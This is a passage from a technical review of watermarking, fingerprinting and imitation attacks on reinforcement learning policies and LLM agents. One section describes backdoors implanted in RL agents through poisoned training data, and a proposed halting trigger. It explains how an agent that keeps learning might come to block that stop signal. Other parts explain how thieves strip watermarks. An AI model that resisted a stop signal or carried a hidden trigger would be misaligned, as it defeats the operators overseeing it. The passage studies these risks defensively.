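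### FLARE, a test that leaves training alone

Tekgul and Asokan (2023) did test altered copies in *FLARE*, but with a different method. FLARE is a fingerprint, so it relies on a peculiarity the policy already has, and the owner doesn't have to train anything into it. It works on policies that take images as input.

The owner searches for a mask, a faint fixed pattern that makes the policy choose wrong actions when added to almost any screen. The owner keeps the mask only if it doesn't mislead independently trained policies in the same way. To check a suspect policy, a verifier runs it on the normal game, adds the mask for 40 steps, and compares its actions with the original policy's actions on the same masked screens. If at least half the actions agree, the mask counts as a vote for "stolen". The verifier repeats this with ten masks and accepts the majority result.

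Tekgul and Asokan made fingerprints for six policies trained with A2C, DQN and PPO on the Atari games Pong and MsPacman. Unaltered copies agreed with the originals almost all the time, and FLARE didn't identify any independent policy as stolen. Tekgul and Asokan then fine-tuned the copies. The loss in the table is a share of the difference between the original policy's score and the worst possible score.

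| Policy | Votes for "stolen" (of 10) after 50, 100 and 200 episodes | Score lost after 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 10, 10, 10 | none |
| Pong, DQN | 10, 10, 9 | none |
| Pong, PPO | 9, 9, 9 | none |
| MsPacman, A2C | 9, 8, 6 | none |
| MsPacman, DQN | 2, 1, 2 | 87% |
| MsPacman, PPO | 4, 0, 3 | 51% |

FLARE missed the fine-tuned copies of the MsPacman policies trained with DQN and PPO. Tekgul and Asokan still count it as robust, because fine-tuning had ruined those copies and a thief would gain little from them. That is reasonable, but a thief who was better at fine-tuning might remove the fingerprint without lowering the policy's score, and these runs can't rule that out.

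They also pruned the networks' weakest connections, then fine-tuned the networks for 200 episodes. The A2C copy in Pong still received 9 of 10 votes after losing half its connections and 6 after losing three quarters, and in both cases it played as well as before. With 90% removed, it received 3 votes, but it had also lost its entire score.

Adversarial training is a more serious threat because it teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs, and the masks are such changes. After adversarial training, the DQN copy in Pong received no votes and played as well as before. The owner can counter this by adversarially training the original before making the fingerprints. Copies that the thief then trained again received 8 or 9 votes in Pong. In MsPacman, the best copy received 7 votes, while the final one received 1 but lost 55% of its score.

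False claims mostly failed against FLARE when the masks were as faint as the method requires, though one succeeded against the PPO policy in Pong. Tekgul and Asokan recommend that the judge limit the strength of the masks and test them on independent policies. They didn't run the same tests on the 2019 watermark, so the comparison between the two methods remains open. FLARE does have the advantage that its test runs during normal play, where a simple check for out-of-range states finds nothing.

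### A backdoor and an off switch

Behzadan and Hsu suggest two other uses for their method but test neither.

The same technique could be used maliciously, to train a self-driving policy to do something harmful when it meets a particular sequence of states. Fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of generated inputs, might never produce that sequence. *TrojDRL* (2019), which Kiourti and colleagues posted three months before Behzadan and Hsu's paper, had already established the general threat. They implanted hidden behaviours in deep reinforcement learning agents by altering as little as 0.025% of the training data, along with some of the rewards. Behzadan and Hsu suggest looking for such backdoors in the activity inside the network. If that worked, thieves could presumably use it to look for watermarks.

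The other use is as a halting signal. Behzadan and Hsu propose training the policy to enter a halting mode when it receives a secret sequence of states. This addresses the switch-off problem, in which an agent that earns reward only by continuing its task may learn to prevent people from stopping it.

This could give operators a reliable stop command for an agent that isn't trying to avoid one. Halting would be the rewarded action in the trigger states, so the agent wouldn't have to value being stopped. In Behzadan and Hsu's construction, no normal state leads to a trigger state. The agent therefore never experiences the signal as the end of its rewards, and normal training wouldn't teach it to avoid the signal.

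That protection could disappear if the agent keeps learning after operators start using the signal, because it would then learn which situations lead to being halted and how much reward it loses there. An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions might work this out without ever experiencing the signal. In either case, it would have the same reason to block the signal as to block an ordinary off switch, since being stopped would still conflict with finishing the task.

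There are practical obstacles too. The CartPole network receives only the current state and has no memory, so it can't recognise a sequence. It chooses an action for each state separately, and the watermark environment puts the states in order. It would resume its task as soon as normal observations returned, unless the operator kept sending trigger states or other software kept the stop in force. The policy also needs a safe action, and CartPole allows only a push to the left or right.

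## What protects a policy against an attacker who only watches it?

The watermark in one of the two June 2019 papers does not help the owner against the imitation attack in the other, because an imitator never sees the watermark states.

### A copy without the watermark

A year later, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, tested what happens when someone imitates a watermarked policy. Their attacker can run the target in its normal environment and record its states and actions, but doesn't know its network, its action probabilities or the algorithm that trained it. The attacker also goes beyond watching by training agents in that environment.

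The first step is to identify the training algorithm. Chen and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR). They recorded 50 action sequences from each agent and trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one action at a time, to name the algorithm from the actions alone. In CartPole, the network was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 54% for ACER to 99% for PPO.

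They split the recordings at random, so the same agent could contribute to both the training and test data, which tends to inflate accuracy. But the classifier also averaged between 72% and 80% accuracy on new agents with different learning rates, training lengths or network depths, so algorithms seem to produce a recognisable style of play.

The second step is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator, against each other. The generator is a policy that acts in the environment. The discriminator receives states and actions and estimates whether they came from the target or the generator. The generator earns more reward the more often the discriminator attributes its behaviour to the target, so training pushes its behaviour towards the target's.

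In mathematical terms, GAIL reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the target's behaviour p and the copy's behaviour q:

D(p, q) = KL(p, m) + KL(q, m), with m = (p + q)/2

Here KL(p, m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) over all outcomes x. D is zero when p and q are identical. Unlike DQfD, the generator learns from the discriminator's output instead of the environment's reward, but it still has to train in the environment.

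Knowing the target's training algorithm helps the attacker, because the generator needs a training algorithm of its own. In one run, a PPO generator imitating a PPO target matched its reward on the second attempt, but one imitating an ACER target never matched its target's reward. Chen and colleagues repeat the imitation until the copy scores as well as the target, so their attacker must also be able to measure the score.

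They then measured how closely the copy's actions matched the target's, which the 2019 paper had not done. For PPO, the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities was below 0.05 in 97% of the states tested, about as small as between two samples from the target itself. An independently trained PPO agent differed from the target much more. GAIL had therefore copied this particular policy rather than merely learnt the task.

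For the watermark test, Chen and colleagues put a mark of Behzadan and Hsu's type into A2C, PPO and DQN policies for CartPole, with three policies per algorithm. The imitated policies matched the originals' scores in normal play but scored very differently in the watermark environment. The mark was gone in all three cases. (It was also less reliable in the A2C and PPO originals than in the DQN. They choose actions partly at random, and one wrong action ends the watermark episode.)

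Chen and colleagues call their attack the first model extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning, but Behzadan and Hsu had already imitated policies from passive observation and used the copies for adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues cite the 2019 watermark paper but not the imitation paper that Behzadan and Hsu posted in the same month. They still have a good claim to the first measured, faithful copy of a policy whose training algorithm the attacker doesn't know.

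### Playing a slightly worse action at random

Chen and colleagues suggest that more randomness in the target's behaviour might make imitation harder, but they don't test this. Behzadan and Hsu had sketched a defence of that kind in 2019, and Behzadan developed it with Piazza, a colleague at New Haven. *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2021) defines it with two settings, δ and ρ.

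In each state, the agent lists every action whose Q-value is less than ρ below that of the best action. With probability δ it plays the best action. Otherwise it picks at random from the list, or plays the best action if the list is empty.

CRoP adds randomness only where the choice of action hardly matters. With ρ at 0.01, for example, a CartPole agent could push the cart either way if the two Q-values were 90 and 89.995, but could take only the best action when the pole is about to fall.

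The expected loss at each step is at most (1 − δ)ρ, because the agent deviates with probability 1 − δ and loses less than ρ when it does. With δ at 0.7 and ρ at 0.01, that is 0.003 points per step, or 0.6 points over 200 steps. But the bound depends on accurate Q-values, which are a network's estimates and could easily be wrong by more than 0.01. Piazza and Behzadan caution that the bound limits the expected loss, not the true loss.

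The defense also adds too little work to deter many attackers. Someone who wants to record t best actions needs about t/δ observations, which is 43% more than t when δ is 0.7. This calculation assumes that the attacker can return to a state and sample it again until the best action appears. Piazza and Behzadan also calculate that an attacker would need much more data to collect nearly every possible sequence of best and second-best actions, but an imitator learns state by state and doesn't need those sequences.

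They tested CRoP on Breakout, CartPole and Space Invaders. The targets were double DQNs, a refinement of the DQN, and the imitators used DQfD. Early in training, imitators that learnt from randomised demonstrations generally scored below those that learnt from ordinary ones. CRoP therefore slowed the imitators but did not stop them. This is unsurprising, because DQfD goes on to practise in the environment and can correct what it learnt from poor demonstrations.

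### Could the imitator just take the most common action?

With δ at 0.7, the best action is also the most frequent one in every state. If there is only one other action, an attacker who sees the same state five times and picks the majority action will be right at least 84% of the time. With 21 observations, this rises to about 97%. CartPole states rarely repeat exactly, but a network trained on many similar states averages over them in much the same way.

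Unmodified DQfD does this too. Its large-margin loss pushes the recorded action's value 0.8 above the others. When recordings of a state conflict, the loss is smallest if the more frequent action leads by the full 0.8, so the randomness averages out with enough recordings.

The owner could lower δ until the best action is no longer the most common. An entry for a CartPole agent in Piazza and Behzadan's appendix seems to show this, although its δ and ρ values were probably swapped. With the listed values, δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.01, the agent should try to deviate in about 600 of its 2,000 steps, but the table lists 1,979 attempts, which fits δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.7. The agent found an acceptable alternative 1,345 times, so it made the push it rated worse in two thirds of its steps, and it still lasted the full 200 steps in all ten episodes.

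A majority vote over those recordings would often give the wrong push. But the attacker wouldn't need the right one, because the randomised policy gets a perfect score, and a copy that reproduces its behaviour, randomness included, should get one too. This limits any defence like CRoP, since the owner has to run a good policy to get good results, and the attacker records that policy.

### Hiding which policy is playing

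An owner can get around this limit by hiding information that an imitator needs. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train several policies together and choose one at random to play each full episode. The recordings don't show which policy was playing, so an imitator that learns one action rule from all of them will in effect switch between policies at every step.

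To see why this could hurt, imagine two policies that go round an obstacle in opposite directions. Each gets past it, but an agent that keeps switching between them may go back and forth in front of it. Zhan and colleagues train for this kind of conflict by maximising

(ensemble's reward) − β × (reward of a copy that mixes the policies)

where β sets how much the owner will sacrifice to harm the copy.

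They tested two policies on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent loses a point for every step before it reaches a corner. An optimal policy averages −9. The ensemble averaged −16.24, while an imitator trained on a million recorded steps averaged −44.27. When Zhan and colleagues trained an ordinary ensemble to about the same standard, its copy matched it. So the protection works against this imitator, even with plenty of data, but the owner's agent takes nearly twice as long as an optimal one to reach the corner.

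The imitator can counter this by using the earlier steps of an episode to work out which policy is playing. In preliminary tests, Zhan and colleagues trained ensembles against an observer with a memory, and the ensemble and its copy either both performed well or both performed badly. They conclude that a sufficiently capable observer can imitate any policy. They do not consider imitators that practise in the environment, such as those using GAIL or DQfD.

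### Putting the mark in ordinary behaviour

If the owner can't stop imitation, a watermark in the policy's normal behaviour might at least pass to the copy. The temporal watermark of 2021 was a first step towards this, and four of its authors had also worked on the GAIL attack. Chen and colleagues place the mark in what they call damage-free states, which are states from normal play where the policy has no strong preference and any other action would still allow a good final score. CRoP exploits much the same freedom to choose among actions, but the watermark uses it to carry a signal.

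The owner finds sequences of such states by trying the alternative actions in a simulator, then trains the policy with an extra reward for choosing a different action in those states. In CartPole, the extra reward applies only to every second state, because choosing a different action in every state would topple the pole. After training, the owner records the policy's new action probabilities along each sequence, which is six states long in CartPole.

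To check a suspect policy, the owner places it in the first state and collects 10,000 actions, then repeats this for the later states. For the policy to count as marked, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recorded probabilities must be no more than 0.5. When the mark was part of training from the start, the test identified 96.7% of marked CartPole policies and wrongly flagged 4.2% of unmarked ones. After 50 more episodes of training, it still identified 95% of the marked policies.

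Chen and colleagues didn't test imitation. They dismiss distillation, which trains a new network on an old one's outputs, as needing too much data and computation to be practical. This claim is hard to reconcile with the GAIL attack, which copied CartPole policies after a few attempts.

The result of such a test is hard to predict. GAIL reproduces action probabilities closely, which should help the mark survive. But while embedding the mark, Chen and colleagues had to restart the game from a chosen position every ten episodes to make sure the marked states came up. If those states are rare in normal play, an imitator will have few examples of them.

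### Marks in a robot's random noise

CoNoCo, the method Amir and colleagues proposed in December 2025, needs no special states at all. Many robot policies output an average action and a scale for the random noise to add to it:

action = μ + Σ × noise

CoNoCo replaces the ordinary noise with noise generated from a secret key and concentrated in a chosen band of frequencies. Any single action has the same probabilities as before, and only the pattern of actions over time differs.

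The verifier regenerates the secret noise and measures its coherency with the robot's recorded movements. Coherency works like a correlation coefficient for each frequency. A fixed linear transformation, such as the one from motor force to speed in a simple machine, doesn't reduce it. If the watermark has S times the power of everything else at some frequency, the squared coherency there is S/(S + 1).

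Amir and colleagues detected the mark reliably in 50-second motion-capture recordings of a real wheeled robot, and almost perfectly in rendered video of simulated ones. Detection failed with the wrong key. They discuss distillation but don't test it. They concede it may be effective, but argue that collecting enough data would be expensive and that the copy would probably perform worse.

Imitation will probably remove the mark. An imitator that learns one state at a time can learn the average action and the amount of noise, but it will then generate its own noise. The secret sequence comes from a generator outside the network, so even a thief who copies the weights could fail to copy the sequence.

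Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 watermark for robot models appeared in the previous section, did measure this. Their models build each group of actions from a random starting vector z, and the owner replaces it with

√(1 − β²) z + βr

where r is a random-looking vector generated from a secret key. The mixture has exactly the same distribution as z. To verify a robot, the owner searches for the starting vectors that best explain its actions and compares them with the key's.

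When Liu and colleagues trained new models by behaviour cloning on the marked models' actions, detection fell to chance. The probability that a marked run scored higher than an unmarked one (the area under the curve) was 0.504 and 0.508 for the two models, where chance is 0.5.

They also tried a mark that was easier to learn. They used the robot's current state to select one of 20 to 160 fixed biases for the starting vector, so similar situations produced similar deviations. The score after cloning was between 0.74 and 0.87. But repeating the biases changes the distribution of the noise, and having so few of them leaves far fewer possible keys. An imitator can't learn a mark that looks just like fresh noise, so the owner has to make the mark less secret for it to survive cloning.

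A visible pattern is also easier to remove. Liu and colleagues added a mark between 1 and 2 Hz directly to a robot's actions, then filtered out that band. Detection from a single run fell from 82% to 17% for one model and from 95% to 18% for the other, and the filtering changed the actions only modestly. Amir and colleagues argue that such filtering damages the policy, but their evidence is an artificial signal with 60% of its content in the secret band. Filtering would do much less damage to a policy whose actions have little content in that band.

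### Watermarks for AI agents

In 2026 several groups designed watermarks for agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by calling tools or other programs. One of these, *LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), separates the mark from the agent's normal work, as the 2019 scheme did. It keeps the mark in a branch of the agent that runs only when a request contains a valid cryptographic code, which the owner hides in ordinary details such as a date or a budget. Without the key, the chance of triggering the branch is negligible, so normal work stays unchanged.

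This avoids a weakness of the CartPole watermark, whose impossible states a thief can easily filter out. But LoRo-Mark addresses repackaging, in which someone resells access to the original agent under another name, so the branch survives because the original is still running. Records of ordinary requests wouldn't contain the branch, so a new agent trained on them wouldn't learn it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) address imitation directly in *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)*. They protect a routing policy, which assigns each part of a task to one of several specialised agents. Customers and auditors often see logs of its decisions, and a competitor could use those logs to train a new router.

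DUOW gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1 for its suitability and current workload. If the top two scores are close enough, a secret key determines which candidate gets the job. At the default settings, the gap must be smaller than (1 − s)², where s is the top score, so if the best candidate scores 0.8, the second must score above 0.76. CRoP is similar, but it chooses at random instead of using a key. Even when DUOW watermarked every available decision, the system kept at least 99.2% of its original success rate.

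Zhang and colleagues then trained two language models on the marked logs. On tasks from the training logs, the researchers could usually recover more than 95% of the mark from these copies. The table shows recovery on new tasks for copies based on Llama 3.1, with a 60% embedding rate. They compared their watermark with AgentMark, an earlier watermark for agents.

| Routing benchmark | AgentMark | DUOW |
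|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 9.86% | 27.59% |
| DBBench | 6.90% | 37.29% |
| Gorilla-HF | 8.24% | 29.31% |
| Gorilla-TF | 6.45% | 10.91% |

DUOW does better than AgentMark, but most of its mark still doesn't carry over to new tasks. The copies seem largely to have memorised the marked decisions. The mark could still help an owner who knows which logs the thief used and can send the tasks in those logs to the suspect system.

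The experiment also needs a comparison with a copy trained on unmarked logs. Even when DUOW marks every available decision, its choices match the router's normal ones about half the time, so a router that wasn't trained on the marked logs would make many of the same choices. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of the mark their test would find in such a router.
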